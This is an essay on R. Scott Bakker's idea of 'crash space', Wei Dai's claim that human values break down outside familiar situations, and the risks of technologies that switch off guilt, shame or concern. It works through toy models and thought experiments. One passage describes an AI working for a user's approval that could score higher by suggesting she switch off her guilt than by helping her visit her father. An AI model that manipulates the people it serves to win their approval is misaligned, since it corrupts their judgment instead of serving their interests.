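# Crash Space and the Modification of Human Evaluative Faculties

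## What a crash space is and how a changed evaluator could enter one

A crash space is a kind of problem that people seem to have the right mental tools to solve, but on which those tools fail. The Canadian novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker defined the term in the postscript to his short story *Crash Space* (2015), published in the journal Midwest Studies in Philosophy. The story's characters can adjust their own emotions at will. Bakker worried that if people alter the faculties they judge with, their judgments will stop working. The idea is relevant to ethics, the debate over human enhancement and the design of AI systems that try to do what people judge to be good.

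Suppose a woman, Mara, has a device that can switch off guilt. Her father lives in a care home, she has not visited him since the spring, and the thought of it spoils most of her evenings. On Sunday night she switches the guilt off. On Friday a friend asks her whether that was a good thing to do. Mara says yes, because she has slept and caught up at work, and nothing about the week troubles her. She is being honest, but guilt is one of the main ways a person finds out that a week like this has gone wrong, and she no longer has it.

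Mara is the *evaluator*, the person whose judgments say how good an outcome is. The word can also mean the faculties she judges with, including guilt. Her "yes" on Friday is a *verdict*, a single judgment of value. A *standard* is the rule, or the body of verdicts, by which someone scores outcomes, for example "a week is good if Mara approves of it". Switching off her guilt is a *modification*, a direct technical change to an evaluator's emotions, mood or thinking, by a drug, a device or other means. The example standard doesn't specify whether Mara has to approve with her guilt intact or switched off. On Sunday afternoon, when it was still intact, she might well have called the coming week bad.

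### Heuristics, cues and neglect

Bakker defines a crash space as a domain of problems where mental tools "seem to fit the description, but cannot seem to get the job done". A person in a crash space reaches an answer that feels like any other answer of its kind but fails to settle what such answers used to settle. Someone who knows no Finnish and opens a Finnish contract is not in a crash space, because no reading of it comes to mind and no tool seems to fit.

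Bakker's explanation of how a good tool can fail this quietly starts with heuristics. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that solves a problem from a few cues, and it works only while the cues stay reliable. A cue is a small, noticeable sign of something the person cannot see. In *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips. An interview with R. Scott Bakker*, Bakker told Krašovec and Bauer that he doesn't need to see inside another person's head to know what that person is doing, because he and that person belong to the same species and share enough background for the cues to be sufficient. Gestures and tones of voice are the clearest examples. *The 'Sapir Line' and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse* (Bakker, 2026) draws on the linguist Edward Sapir, who described them as a code that nobody has written down and everybody understands. People return a smile, or notice that the mood in a room has turned unfriendly,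 without being able to state the rule they followed.

These shortcuts take very little to trigger. Bakker gives the example of the Heider-Simmel animation, a short film in which a few geometric shapes move around a hollow box. Nearly everyone who watches it sees a small drama, usually a big bully keeping two little ones apart. He also describes Cyberball, a computer game of catch that psychologists use to study rejection. A program controls the other two players, but the person in the brain scanner believes they are human. After a while, the program stops throwing the ball to the person. The exclusion hurts and activates brain regions that physical pain also activates, even though no human has rejected the player.

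*Neglect* is Bakker's word for everything a heuristic leaves out. Leaving things out is what lets the heuristic work with little effort, so the word does not imply carelessness. Mara's guilt responds to a parent, a promise and a long silence, and it pushes her to phone. It works without information about how her brain produces the feeling, as long as that background stays the same. In *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* (2015), Bakker states this condition as a requirement that the cues keep a reliable relation to the systems they stand for. Because people neglect the background, nothing alerts them when it changes.

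Bakker's *Enlightenment How?* (2018) takes an everyday example, the evening news, from the psychologist Steven Pinker. People estimate danger partly by how easily frightening events come to mind. For most of human history that was a fair guide, because the frightening events a person knew of had mostly happened nearby. A nightly broadcast collects them from a whole country or the whole world. The viewer's sense of threat rises, though the danger on their own street may be unchanged or lower. People still use the same shortcut, but the ease of recalling frightening events no longer tracks nearby danger as it once did.

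### Changing the surroundings and changing the judge

The news is a change in people's surroundings, and Bakker's postscript sharply distinguishes such changes from changes to people themselves. He argues that engineering the environment gradually produces *local* crash spaces, areas of life where intuitions have become maladaptive. He mentions irrational fears and the "modern malaise".

New information can do the same. Bakker recalled to Krašovec and Bauer that teachers used to call some pupils lazy, and the judgment had its uses. Then psychologists began to identify the mechanisms behind poor performance. People tend to withdraw blame once they hear a causal explanation, so each new diagnosis leaves fewer cases where "lazy" seems fair. If every failure has some cause in the brain, it is hard to see where people should stop withdrawing blame. Bakker finds the reverse pattern in the criminal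 courts. Evidence of a brain abnormality can reduce a defendant's responsibility and therefore the sentence, but after conviction the same sort of evidence can count as a sign of danger and keep the person in prison longer. He cites research from 2013 in which prisoners with low activity in the anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain, were about twice as likely to reoffend. Each step looks sensible alone, but together they may mean that the people least responsible for what they did serve the most time, which offends the intuition that punishment should follow responsibility.

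Bakker does not think a better definition of "responsibility" would help. However people define it, the word keeps triggering the old reflexes, much as a line drawing of a cube keeps flipping between two orientations for a viewer who knows it is flat. He also denies that there was ever a "heuristic Eden" in which instincts matched circumstances. He claims only that moral judgment, which was always messy, is losing some of the conditions it relied on.

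That caveat shows a weakness in the definition. To say that a tool no longer works, one has to know what it was for, and people disagree about what moral judgment is for. A school that stops calling children lazy and starts finding out why they struggle may be judging them better than before. Bakker admits that the change feels more enlightened, but replies that this feeling comes from the same faculties whose reliability is in doubt. The reply has some force, but the sense that something has gone wrong comes from those faculties too. The courtroom is the better example for him, because the intuitions there conflict with one another and nobody has to say from outside which of them is correct.

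Changing a person has wider effects than changing her surroundings. If Mara moves to a strange city, some of the cues she relies on become unreliable, but the rest still work. If she alters the faculty that reads the cues, her surroundings stay the same, but every situation that involves that faculty now strikes her differently, including her father's silence, a colleague's hurt look, and a promise she is about to make. In the postscript, Bakker writes that engineering ourselves transforms our relation to all contexts simultaneously, in ways large or small. He suggests, for example, that a technology for wiping painful memories on a mass scale might conceivably destroy us, and that all anyone can say beforehand is that it would be disruptive somehow.

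"All contexts" is too strong taken literally, since Mara can still park the car and read a timetable as before without guilt. A weaker but still troubling claim holds. Because people neglect the workings of their own faculties, Mara cannot list in advance the situations in which guilt helped her. She will find some of them by making mistakes, and she may never find others, because guilt helped her notice such mistakes. Without guilt, there is also less to stop her from switching off something else.

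Mara's device can also mislead other people. Her friend sees how relaxed she is on Friday and concludes that her father must be fine, since a daughter who had neglected him would ordinarily look uneasy. The friend has not been modified, but the device has changed the friend's surroundings and made a once dependable cue unreliable. In *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism* (2015), Bakker generalises this into an "Augmentation Paradox", in which improving one inherited capacity degrades the others that depend on its old form.

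### Dai's small region

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, reached a similar view from machine learning. A program trained on examples usually handles new cases that resemble them but can fail badly on cases that do not. Researchers call the move to unfamiliar cases a *distributional shift*. Dai suggests that human values also formed in a narrow range of circumstances and carry over to others about as poorly. Dai thinks a person's value function, meaning whatever in the person ranks outcomes as better or worse, probably makes sense only in a small region of possible situations and produces more or less random rankings outside it.

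Dai had previously thought of the faults in human judgment as similar to ordinary software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare edge cases. His revised picture is a small area of sensible behaviour, with borders that are hard to define, surrounded by a great deal of bad behaviour.

One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures who seem to be sentient. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, and does it still help if the player never intends to resume it? What if an identical copy is running on the same machine? Most people will have some feeling about the first question but much less confidence in their feeling about the last. Always leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it wastes computing power if shutting the game down would be harmless.

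People who replied to Dai questioned the word "random". They asked what could make a person's verdict about an alien situation *wrong* if that person's values are the standard, and suggested that people might simply be indifferent to such a situation. Dai conceded part of this, since values seem to apply to a person's mental model of a situation, and a sufficiently alien situation produces no model and therefore no verdict. But Dai held that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood has a better claim on a person than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and a haphazard extrapolation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

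Another objection was that people can reason. They can often tell when they are out of their depth, and explicit reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image-recognition programs can fail on pictures that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. Dai agreed that the comparison is imperfect and answered that a wrong but extremely persuasive argument might do to human reasoning what an altered picture does to such a program. Nobody has measured the region, and Dai offered the claim as an intuition, without a formal theory. The objection about reasoning gives some reason to think the region is larger than "small" suggests, but not that it is unlimited. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes distributional shifts as a source of human safety problems.

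Bakker and Dai disagree about what anyone can do about it. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning might find a right way to extend values outwards from the part that makes sense. Bakker expects reasoning in moral terms to produce only "gerrymandered solutions", because it relies on the same shortcuts that have failed.

### Strange situations, changed faculties and new facts

There is reason to distrust the verdicts of both Dai's gamer and Mara on Friday, but the remedies differ. The gamer, whose faculties are ordinary, faces an extraordinary problem and can wait, consult other people and look for a similar, familiar case. Mara's problem is an ordinary one, a father waiting for a call, but her faculties have been altered. She can take the same steps, though she will weigh what she hears without guilt, and it may not occur to her that there is anything to look into.

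Both differ from a person who has merely learned something. Suppose Mara never touches the device. On Wednesday a nurse tells her that her father has made friends at the home and has asked the family to stop fretting about visits. Her guilt lifts, and on Friday she says that the week was fine. Her verdict is the same "yes", and it also replaces a gloomier one. But if she could tell her Sunday-afternoon self what the nurse said, that earlier Mara would understand it and probably agree. If she had used the device instead, she would have no comparable reason to offer. She could say that she feels better, but the earlier Mara never doubted that she would.

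So a rough test is whether the earlier evaluator, with her faculties as they were, could follow the reason for the new verdict. The test is rough partly because a modification can also teach. After a week without guilt, Mara might realise that she had mostly been afraid of what her relatives thought of her, and she could explain that discovery to anyone. Learning can also disable a faculty, if Bakker is right about the pupils whom nobody can call lazy any more. Other cases are hard to classify. One entry in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* discusses people to whom AI has given enormous power, and allows that this power might corrupt their values or might reveal what they were like all along. On the first reading the evaluator has changed, and on the second the same evaluator has met a new situation.

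When the faculties have clearly changed, the question is whether the new verdicts count. By Friday, Mara knows what it is like to live without guilt, which she didn't know on Sunday, but she has also lost something she had on Sunday. Asking her which matters more doesn't help much, because her approval of the device comes from faculties the device changed.

Dai worries that AI systems could corrupt human values while sincerely trying to help, or could do so deliberately for someone who stands to gain. An AI working for Mara's approval could arrange a visit to her father, which would use up a Saturday and might go badly. It could also suggest the switch, which takes a second. If the AI's standard is whatever verdict Mara gives on Friday, the switch may well score higher.

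## The argument that improving one mental faculty disables others

Mara treats guilt as a part she can remove without changing the rest of her mind. Bakker thinks this is rarely possible. *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism* therefore describes an Augmentation Paradox, in which the more people "improve" an inherited mental capacity, the more they degrade all the others that depend on its ancestral form.

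The paradox holds for only some of the ways one capacity can depend on another. Reading faces depends on eyesight, but the eyesight only has to be good enough, so someone whose eyes became sharper than any ancestor's would read faces at least as well as before. Forgiveness, however, may depend on a limit of memory. Quarrels often die down because both sides forget exactly what they said, and a person who could replay every insult might never forgive one. How much damage an improvement does therefore depends on how many other capacities rely on such limits, and Bakker does not say how many do.

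Biology gives some support to both sides. Every part of the body and brain evolved alongside the others, which is a reason to expect trouble when one of them changes. But surgeons can transplant a kidney because organs are fairly self-contained. Guilt seems less self-contained, since it responds to memories, other people's faces and the prospect of blame. The researchers Hills and Hertwig study the trade-offs that limit human thinking. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, Hills accepts that an enhancer could raise someone's capacity for a task that needs more memory, speed or accuracy, but thinks it would be wrong to expect it to improve every ability. This claim is weaker than Bakker's because it allows for a memory drug that has no effect on forgiveness, whereas Bakker expects such a drug to impair forgiveness.

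### Five lines from heuristics to collapse

Bakker worked on the paradox during an online debate in September 2015 about transhumanism, the programme of using technology to extend human life and abilities. The debate grew out of an article by Steve Fuller, which compared people who accept a normal lifespan to zombies. In *Politics as Zombie Warfare* (2015), the philosopher David Roden, who posts as turingcop, objected that transhumanists claim to value reason and so owe their opponents reasons. Bakker doubted that the practice of giving one another reasons would survive transhumanism at all. His argument, which he called "dreadfully simple", appears in *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth*. In paraphrase it runs:

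1. Heuristic thinking depends on stable backgrounds that people take for granted.
2. Social cognition, the thinking people use to understand one another, is heuristic thinking.
3. So social cognition depends on stable backgrounds that people take for granted.
4. Transhumanism transforms those backgrounds.
5. So transhumanism entails the collapse of social cognition.

Bakker thought this might be the master argument for the semantic apocalypse that he had spent years looking for. The semantic apocalypse is his term for the point at which meaning stops helping people understand anything.

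Line 1 restates Bakker's account of heuristics. A nod, for example, is a good sign of agreement only where people nod when they agree.

Line 2 is more open to doubt. In *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, an interview with Krašovec and Bauer in Šum, Bakker calls human social cognition "radically heuristic". He argues that brains are far too complicated for anyone to follow, so our ancestors could only have predicted one another by shortcuts. That seems right for smiles and tones of voice, and probably for most talk of what people want or believe. It is less convincing for a woman who reads a bank statement to find out whether her brother has repaid a loan. She is trying to understand another person, but she works from a record that would look the same whatever her brother felt. If some social cognition works like this, the argument applies only to the rest, though that is a large part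 of life.

The background in line 4 is mostly human biology. People tire, blush, get scared and forget in roughly similar ways, so each person can use their own reactions as a guide to everyone else's. A drug or implant that changes those reactions changes the background, but an artificial knee hardly does, so line 4 is true of some modifications and false of others.

The serious gap is between lines 4 and 5. If one thing depends on another, a change in the second puts the first at risk, but it doesn't follow that the first collapses. A visitor to Bulgaria, where a nod can mean no, gets the answer wrong for a few days and then learns. When people began talking by telephone, they could no longer see faces or gestures, and they learned to hear more in a voice.

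With adolescence in place of transhumanism, the same five-line argument predicts that members of every family with teenagers will lose the ability to understand one another. Parents may feel that this has happened, but it usually passes. In his September 2025 essay *Artificial Meaning*, Bakker describes adolescence as the time when the brain's tools for social life gradually come into use, and holds that they need the pain of social failure to learn what works. This suggests why the loss is usually temporary, since tools that learn from failure can also relearn, given time and feedback.

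So Bakker needs a further premise, that the changes will be too fast or too extensive for people to relearn what the cues mean. If Mara's colleagues need a year to learn what a calm face means on someone with her device, and people change their settings every month, the colleagues will never catch up. Extent matters because people can use one reliable cue to discover that another has failed. The friend who took Mara's calm as a sign that her father was well could have phoned the care home. The friend would have had much less to check against if the device had also changed what Mara remembered and how sincere she sounded, and if the staff at the home had worn devices too.

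Unevenness also matters, perhaps more than either. On the morning of 3 September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. The change was about as fast and complete as a change can be, and drivers coped because they all knew about it and all switched together. If half of them had switched on dates of their own choosing, without telling anybody, it would have been a catastrophe.

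With these conditions added, the missing premise is roughly that people will change in many faculties at once, faster than others can relearn how to read them, and in ways that are invisible and vary from person to person. This premise makes line 5 plausible, but it is a forecast about technology and how people will use it, and nothing in lines 1 to 4 supports it.

### A shop where some members feel no shame

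Suppose forty people own a grocery shop together and take turns at the till. When money goes missing, the treasurer asks whoever was on duty. She has no training in interrogation, but she can usually see when someone is ashamed. Say that 80% of people who have taken money look ashamed when she asks, and so do 10% of people who haven't. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a member is innocent, and the member doesn't look ashamed, that chance rises to 82%.

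Some members then buy a device that switches off shame. Their reasons are good ones. One of them could never speak at meetings, and another used to lie awake over trivial mistakes. They now look calm whatever they have done, and the treasurer doesn't know who they are. Assume for simplicity that they steal neither more nor less than the others. These invented figures show what happens to the meaning of a calm face:

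| Members who have switched off shame | Chance that a calm-looking suspect is innocent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| A quarter | 70% |
| Half | 61% |
| Three quarters | 55% |
| All | 50% |

Nothing in the table looks like a sudden collapse. Even when half the members have the device, the treasurer does somewhat better than a coin toss. An ashamed face is also as reliable a sign of guilt as before, because only members without the device can show one. At the same starting odds, someone who looks ashamed is guilty 89% of the time in every mixed group.

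The treasurer goes wrong because she still takes calm to mean 82%. She trusts too many people, and because she still sees some ashamed faces, she keeps believing that her method works. If all forty members switched off their shame in the same week, she would notice fairly soon that nobody ever looked ashamed, stop relying on faces, and buy a till that records each sale. A partial, hidden change is therefore more likely to put her in a crash space than a complete, visible one.

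The device also puts members who can still feel shame at a disadvantage. By looking at faces, the treasurer catches only thieves who can still feel shame, and the innocent people who come under suspicion for blushing can still feel it too. This gives the remaining members a reason to buy the device. If shame had been stopping some people from stealing, the figures in the table are also too favorable.

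Bakker's paradox also concerns damage inside the person. A member who has switched off shame may joke at a meeting about another member's debts. Before, embarrassment on the other member's behalf would have stopped him. Switching off shame made him less nervous in public, as he wanted, but he had also used that feeling to predict what would humiliate other people.

The shop could partly fix this by having members with the device wear a badge. The treasurer could then read the other members as she always has and rely on receipts for those with badges. The badge wouldn't help the man with the joke, but it would stop her from misreading calm faces. This suggests that much of the harm in Bakker's argument comes from changes that other people cannot see.

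### Agents who can rewrite any part of themselves

Roden calls an agent *hyperplastic* if it can rewrite any part of itself. Suppose Mara's device has many more settings, so that she can adjust how much she loves her father, which memories of him she keeps, and her expression when she lies. On Monday she promises to visit him on Saturday. Her friend expects her to go, because she is loyal and would feel terrible if she didn't. By Wednesday she may be neither loyal nor capable of feeling terrible about it, and she may look just as loyal as before. Mara has the same difficulty predicting her own behaviour, because she may edit her character after thinking "I would never do that".

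Bakker argues in *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* that once hyperplasticity arrives, the relations between cues and the things they stand for become "endlessly variable", which makes the cues useless and heuristic thinking impossible. He uses the word *anarcho-ecology* for surroundings too variable for human heuristics to work in. This is close to the premise that the five lines lacked. It gives Bakker a fairly good argument about a society of people who constantly rewrite themselves, but a much worse one about a society in which some people take a drug for stage fright, although line 4 groups the two together. One commenter on Bakker's *Anarcho-ecologies* doubted that total failure would ever occur, because lesser failures of judgment would probably destroy us first.

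Hyperplastic agents might not use their ability to change, just as most people could move house every year and don't. A Mara who wants friends, a job or a mortgage has reasons to leave parts of herself alone and to prove that she has, perhaps by letting an outside body keep a log of her settings. She would need the log because she can also adjust her manner, so nobody could tell from talking to her whether she had changed. Bakker partly concedes this, since he thinks the only way forward is causal cognition, which means understanding people by tracing what causes what, as an engineer does with a machine. Life among people who knew one another by their logs might be bleak, but they could still predict one another and keep agreements, so it would fall short of the collapse in line 5.

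Roden's conclusion is more cautious than Bakker's. In the turingcop post, he argues that nobody can know in advance that every possible agent must share the conditions of human agency. He thinks we can't tell what would matter to a being with no sense of itself as one lasting agent, including whether it would value a longer life. But he also thinks that the practice of treating one another as people who can give and answer reasons still holds among beings for whom it makes sense, presumably including a shop member without shame. His reasoning supports deep uncertainty about agents very unlike us, but it gives little support to a forecast that ordinary social life will fail as people become more like them.

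### Literacy, farming and the enhanced surgeon

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defines enhancement broadly, as any human action that improves a capacity people normally have or gives them a new one. As Meacham (2015) explains in *The Subject of Enhancement*, Buchanan uses this definition to argue that the harshest criticisms of enhancement drugs seem to apply to every kind of enhancement. Anyone who accepts them must therefore also take a dim view of literacy, institutions and the agricultural revolution, which few people do. The point is strong against Bakker, because literacy and farming plainly transformed the backgrounds that people took for granted, including whom they lived among, how much they had to remember and whose word they had to rely on. If the five lines were right, social cognition should have collapsed long ago.

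Bakker can answer that farming changed people's surroundings, whereas a device like Mara's changes the person. Meacham makes that line harder to draw by arguing that a capacity exists in the relation between an organism and its environment, and that language is an enhancement technology. On this account, our ancestors were already altering their own minds when they learned to talk. Bakker's better reply is about the pace of change. Meacham calls literacy an *assimilated* enhancement because, in societies that depend on writing, reading is now normal and illiteracy is an impairment. That assimilation took many generations, which gave people time to build schools and learn when to trust a document. A device for switching off shame could spread within a few years and, unlike writing, would act directly on blushing, a cue that other people read.

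Meacham also concludes that if technology helped to produce the human subject, the one who thinks and chooses, it might also eliminate that subject through enhancement. This should worry Buchanan's supporters, though Meacham leaves open whether it would be a bad thing. People have already absorbed very large changes to their minds, which is enough to refute the five lines as Bakker wrote them, but it is weaker evidence that they could absorb a fast change to their emotions.

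Buchanan would settle such cases by weighing an enhancement's drawbacks and benefits for society as a whole. *The social impact and the intrusive dimension of enhancement* contains the objection that this weighing would suit only a utopia unlike any existing state, and that it needs accounts of what the enhanced person experiences. Those accounts would help, but they have the same problem as Mara's case, since the man who joked about debts would report that the device had done him nothing but good.

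The philosopher John Danaher turns the worry about lost values into a reason for enhancement. *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* starts from Jerry Cohen's principle that people have reason to keep an existing source of value even when a better one is available. For example, someone who loves their dog Fido would refuse to exchange him for another dog, Rex, even if they were guaranteed to love Rex more. Danaher calls the values that support our present way of life our *evaluative equilibrium*. He argues that automation threatens this equilibrium at work, in government and in private life, and that enhancing people could help protect it.

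Danaher's main example is a surgeon who has spent a lifetime mastering a craft when the hospital buys robots that are more precise and never tire. Patients may do better, but the surgeon loses work that gave life meaning. The hospital could instead have paid for drugs that steady a surgeon's hands and reduce fatigue. Danaher makes a similar proposal for government. The Massachusetts vehicle registry used an algorithm to look for suspiciously similar drivers' photographs, and a match automatically led to a letter cancelling the licence. Implants that sharpened staff eyesight might have let people keep the job of comparing photographs.

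Danaher and Bakker both think that technology is already changing the background, so leaving our brains alone would not preserve it. Danaher admits that a conservative might ideally resist both automation and enhancement, but he doubts that this is feasible. If he is right, Bakker's argument counts against enhancement only if the alternative would do less damage, and line 4 does not include that comparison.

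Danaher's view and the Augmentation Paradox conflict over which enhancements are safe. Danaher sees an advantage in biomedical enhancement's tendency to target generic capacities, such as concentration and mood, because one improvement can help in all three areas of life. If the Augmentation Paradox is even partly right, these are the riskiest capacities to alter, since so many other capacities depend on them. For example, a surgeon who never tires may be slow to see that the nurses are exhausted. Danaher also considers the objection that enhancement would erode gratitude for what we haven't earned, and replies in part that drugs could conserve gratitude and even increase it. That may be true, but if a drug makes people grateful, their thanks no longer show the giver that a present was welcome. Danaher's case is strongest for enhancing steadiness of hand and eyesight, which other people seldom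 use as cues to anything else, and weakest for altering emotions.

### New practices and explicit reasoning

Commenters in an online discussion of *Crash Space* thought Bakker underestimated how well people adapt. One proposed adding reminders, reliable streams of information and AI guidance to people's surroundings so that they would depend less on failing intuitions. The shop's badges and recording till are small examples. Earlier in the discussion, Bakker had predicted that every aid people build to cope with unreliable intuitions would probably make those intuitions fail faster. He had also complained that if everything people do in response counts as coping, even suicide would count.

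The complaint is fair, but his prediction about aids is too sweeping. Some evidence supports it. Danaher cites several studies in which people who relied on assistive software lost some of the ability to do the task themselves, and a treasurer with a recording till may well get worse at reading faces. Meacham describes a similar chain, in which reading contributes to poor eyesight and people then need glasses. But the chain can end there. People with glasses see well enough, and a shop with a good till loses less money than it did when the treasurer relied on noticing blushes.

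In the same discussion, another commenter raised a more awkward limit on new practices by comparing explicit instructions to a cookbook. A cookbook can correct bad habits and teach a beginner, but the beginner must already know how to stir and measure. Likewise, someone at the shop has to decide whether a missing receipt is theft or forgetfulness, and whether a member who took money for a sick child should stay. The members can't settle either question by checking the till, and they will answer both partly with the feelings that some of them have switched off.

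People whose heuristics fail might be able to reason explicitly instead. The AI safety researcher who defended explicit reasoning against Dai fully expected people's quick value judgments to go horribly wrong outside present conditions, which concedes much of Bakker's argument. But if explicit reasoning still works in those conditions, people could lose a heuristic without losing the ability it served.

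Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and enough discussion with friendly people. But he thought it could often be wrong in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would get there. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. This check can fail when both err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want, or when someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai offered Nazism and cults as cases in which other humans had circumvented the check. Mara's device weakens it more directly by removing the guilt that would otherwise conflict with her reasoning that her father hardly notices whether she comes.

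Bakker doubts that conscious deliberation has enough capacity, and in an April 2026 post puts it at 10 bits per second, far less than people take in from a face or a room. Nobody could reason explicitly through every glance and pause in a conversation. But people wouldn't have to if they reasoned only about the cues that had failed, as the shop does when it checks receipts for members with a badge and judges the others by sight.

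Explicit reasoning also has its most impressive record where failures expose mistakes, as when a bridge built on bad calculations falls down. Reasoning about what is worth caring about is corrected less often in this way, and much of the correction comes through guilt, shame and other people's anger. The shop's members might reach a sensible rule if they spent a year arguing about whether to allow the device. But most of them would need to keep their shame until the argument was over, and any member who finds the meetings embarrassing can stop feeling embarrassed at once.

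## How control over one's own emotions can run away

When Mara first switches off her guilt, she can still feel it, so she hesitates, which helps keep her from using the device over trifles. By Wednesday, with her guilt still off, she considers turning down her worry about money too, and she hesitates less. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who solicited Bakker's story for the journal, thinks this could become a vicious cycle, because a person who dampens their guilt and shame a little has less of both to stop them from dampening more.

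### Feelings that work because they are hard to switch off

Schwitzgebel thinks guilt can regulate conduct only if it is at least partly outside a person's direct control. Suppose Mara is tempted to miss her father's birthday. She goes because she expects to feel guilty all evening if she doesn't. With the device, she can expect to feel fine. Knowing that she could press the switch is enough to remove the threat. Parking fines, however large, would fail in the same way if drivers could cancel their own tickets.

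Fear and concern for the future work similarly. A roofer who can dismiss fear at will has less reason to come down when the wind picks up, and someone who can stop caring about next month has less reason to save money for rent. Schwitzgebel says the same about bliss, presumably because a person who could turn it up directly would have little reason to do the things that normally bring it.

All this would be a problem even if people used their devices only once, but repeated use makes it worse. Everyone has reckless evenings when tomorrow seems unimportant, and these usually pass on their own. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who, on such an evening, uses the technology to turn off their concern for tomorrow. They then care less about the future when they choose the next setting, and may well think that a bit less concern would do no harm. He claims only that it might be hard to find a way back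 to moderation.

How hard it is to turn a feeling back on depends on which one a person turns off first. Without guilt, Mara can still notice that her sister has stopped returning her calls, dislike it, and turn the guilt back on for purely selfish reasons. A person without concern for the future has lost most of the selfish reasons too, since nearly all of them are about what happens later.

### Bakker's characters and Mandik's sliders

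*Crash Space* puts a few people with experimental modifications into a situation with someone who has none. Bakker described its topic as "the crash space of autonomy", meaning that technical mastery over ourselves doesn't fit with our intuitions about being free. If Mara could set her courage to 70 out of 100 before a quarrel with her sister, she would have more control over herself than anyone has ever had. But she would then be bolder when she decided whether 70 was enough than she had been when she chose it.

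*Sliders* (2023), a warning letter from an imaginary future by the philosopher Pete Mandik, describes more of the story's world. Mandik credits several of the details to Bakker. Couples review each other's emotional adjustments in a weekly audit. Users tamper with their own shopping preferences, which alarms the investors. Some people practise "double dipping", turning a feeling up and then seeking out whatever normally arouses it. In Mandik's example, someone who sets hilarity to its maximum before seeing a favourite comedian risks laughing themselves into a coma.

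In an older kind of story, people lose control at once rather than gradually. In Larry Niven's science fiction, they send a current into the pleasure centre of the brain through an "ecstasy plug" and forget even to eat. Writers on AI and science fiction call this *wireheading*. Mandik's engineers expect it and guard against it from the start, because a user who sits rigid with pleasure is easy to spot. Their defences work less well against users who edit several feelings at once and encourage one another. These users first turn down the revulsion that would ordinarily have stopped them, and some go on to torture and murder with their remorse set low.

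These stories can make a mechanism easier to imagine, but they are not evidence of how often it would operate, because their authors chose the endings.

### A toy model of falling concern

A small piece of arithmetic makes the cycle more definite. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *c* be a person's concern for the future, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). At each step the person has a chance to adjust the device, and concern changes by this rule:

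next *c* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(*r* − *k*·*c*)

Here *k* is the rate of dampening and *r* is an outside pull back towards full concern. Multiplied out, the rule changes *c* in two ways at each step. Dampening removes *k*·*c*·(1 − *c*). This is small when concern is nearly full, because someone who cares about the future mostly leaves the setting alone, and also near zero, because little concern is left to remove. The outside pull adds *r*·(1 − *c*), which grows as the person drifts, much as friends worry more about someone who acts more strangely.

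With *k* = 0.5, no outside pull and a start at 0.9, concern falls to 0.86, 0.79, 0.71, 0.61 and then 0.49, and it tends to 0. The drop grows from less than 0.05 in the first step to about 0.12 in the fifth. From a start at 0.99, concern takes six steps to fall to 0.89, then only five more to reach 0.47. A person who checked on herself early would therefore find little to worry about, and later she would be less inclined to check.

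The outside pull changes where the slide ends:

| Outside pull *r* (with *k* = 0.5) | Concern after 5 steps | After 10 steps | Where it settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1 |

As long as *r* is smaller than *k*, concern settles at *r* divided by *k*. It recovers fully only if *r* is at least as large as *k*, and very slowly if the two are equal. A weak pull still helps, since a person who settles at 0.2 has some reason left to ask for help. The exact threshold depends on the formula. Only evidence from people whose moods have been altered could show whether real values of *k* are large, or whether the slide happens at all.

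### What could pull a person back

Friends are the obvious source of *r*. They notice that Mara has stopped planning anything and tell her so. But if she listens to them only because she cares what becomes of her, their influence shrinks along with her concern. The model can include this by replacing the constant *r* with *s*·*c*, a pull of strength *s* that works only through the concern she has left. The rule then becomes next *c* = *c* + *c*(1 − *c*)(*s* − *k*). With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5, her concern falls slowly but never stops falling, and it drops below 0.2 within about forty steps. A constant pull of only 0.1 would have held it at 0.2, so a weaker pull can preserve more of her concern in the end if it doesn't depend on that concern.

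A time limit is independent in this way, because a device set to restore Mara's guilt every Sunday evening does so whether or not she still sees the point. She could also let her sister control the settings, so that any reduction needs her sister's agreement. But her sister would have to leave her own emotions unaltered. The weekly audits used by Bakker's couples protect them less if both partners have been adjusting themselves all week.

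The engineers in Mandik's story try an automatic version. When a user's double dip approaches a dangerous level, the software resets the feelings to roughly what they were before the implant and locks the user out for an hour. Hackers make a living by removing the locks. Mandik calls one result of the monitoring a paradox. People bought the device to know and govern themselves better, but officials and companies end up watching their thoughts and can change the settings remotely.

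Other people can also make the problem worse. Mandik's hackers work in groups whose members goad each other to further extremes, which would make *r* negative in the model. Sudden recovery is dangerous too. Some of Mandik's murderers fail to lower their remorse quickly enough, feel it in full, and kill themselves. Restoring someone's guilt after a year without it might need as much care as removing it.

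His narrator praises the safeguards in meditation and similar old traditions. These also change how people feel, but slowly, over years of effort, which lowers *k*. Students usually make the changes among teachers and companions with ethical commitments, which raises *r*. The narrator admits that neither safeguard is perfect.

### Gandhi and the million-dollar pills

A person can end up somewhere they would have refused to go even if the steps never get larger. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because, as a pacifist, he doesn't want the deaths that would follow. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very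 unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives through a charity, so he accepts. He then receives the same offer repeatedly.

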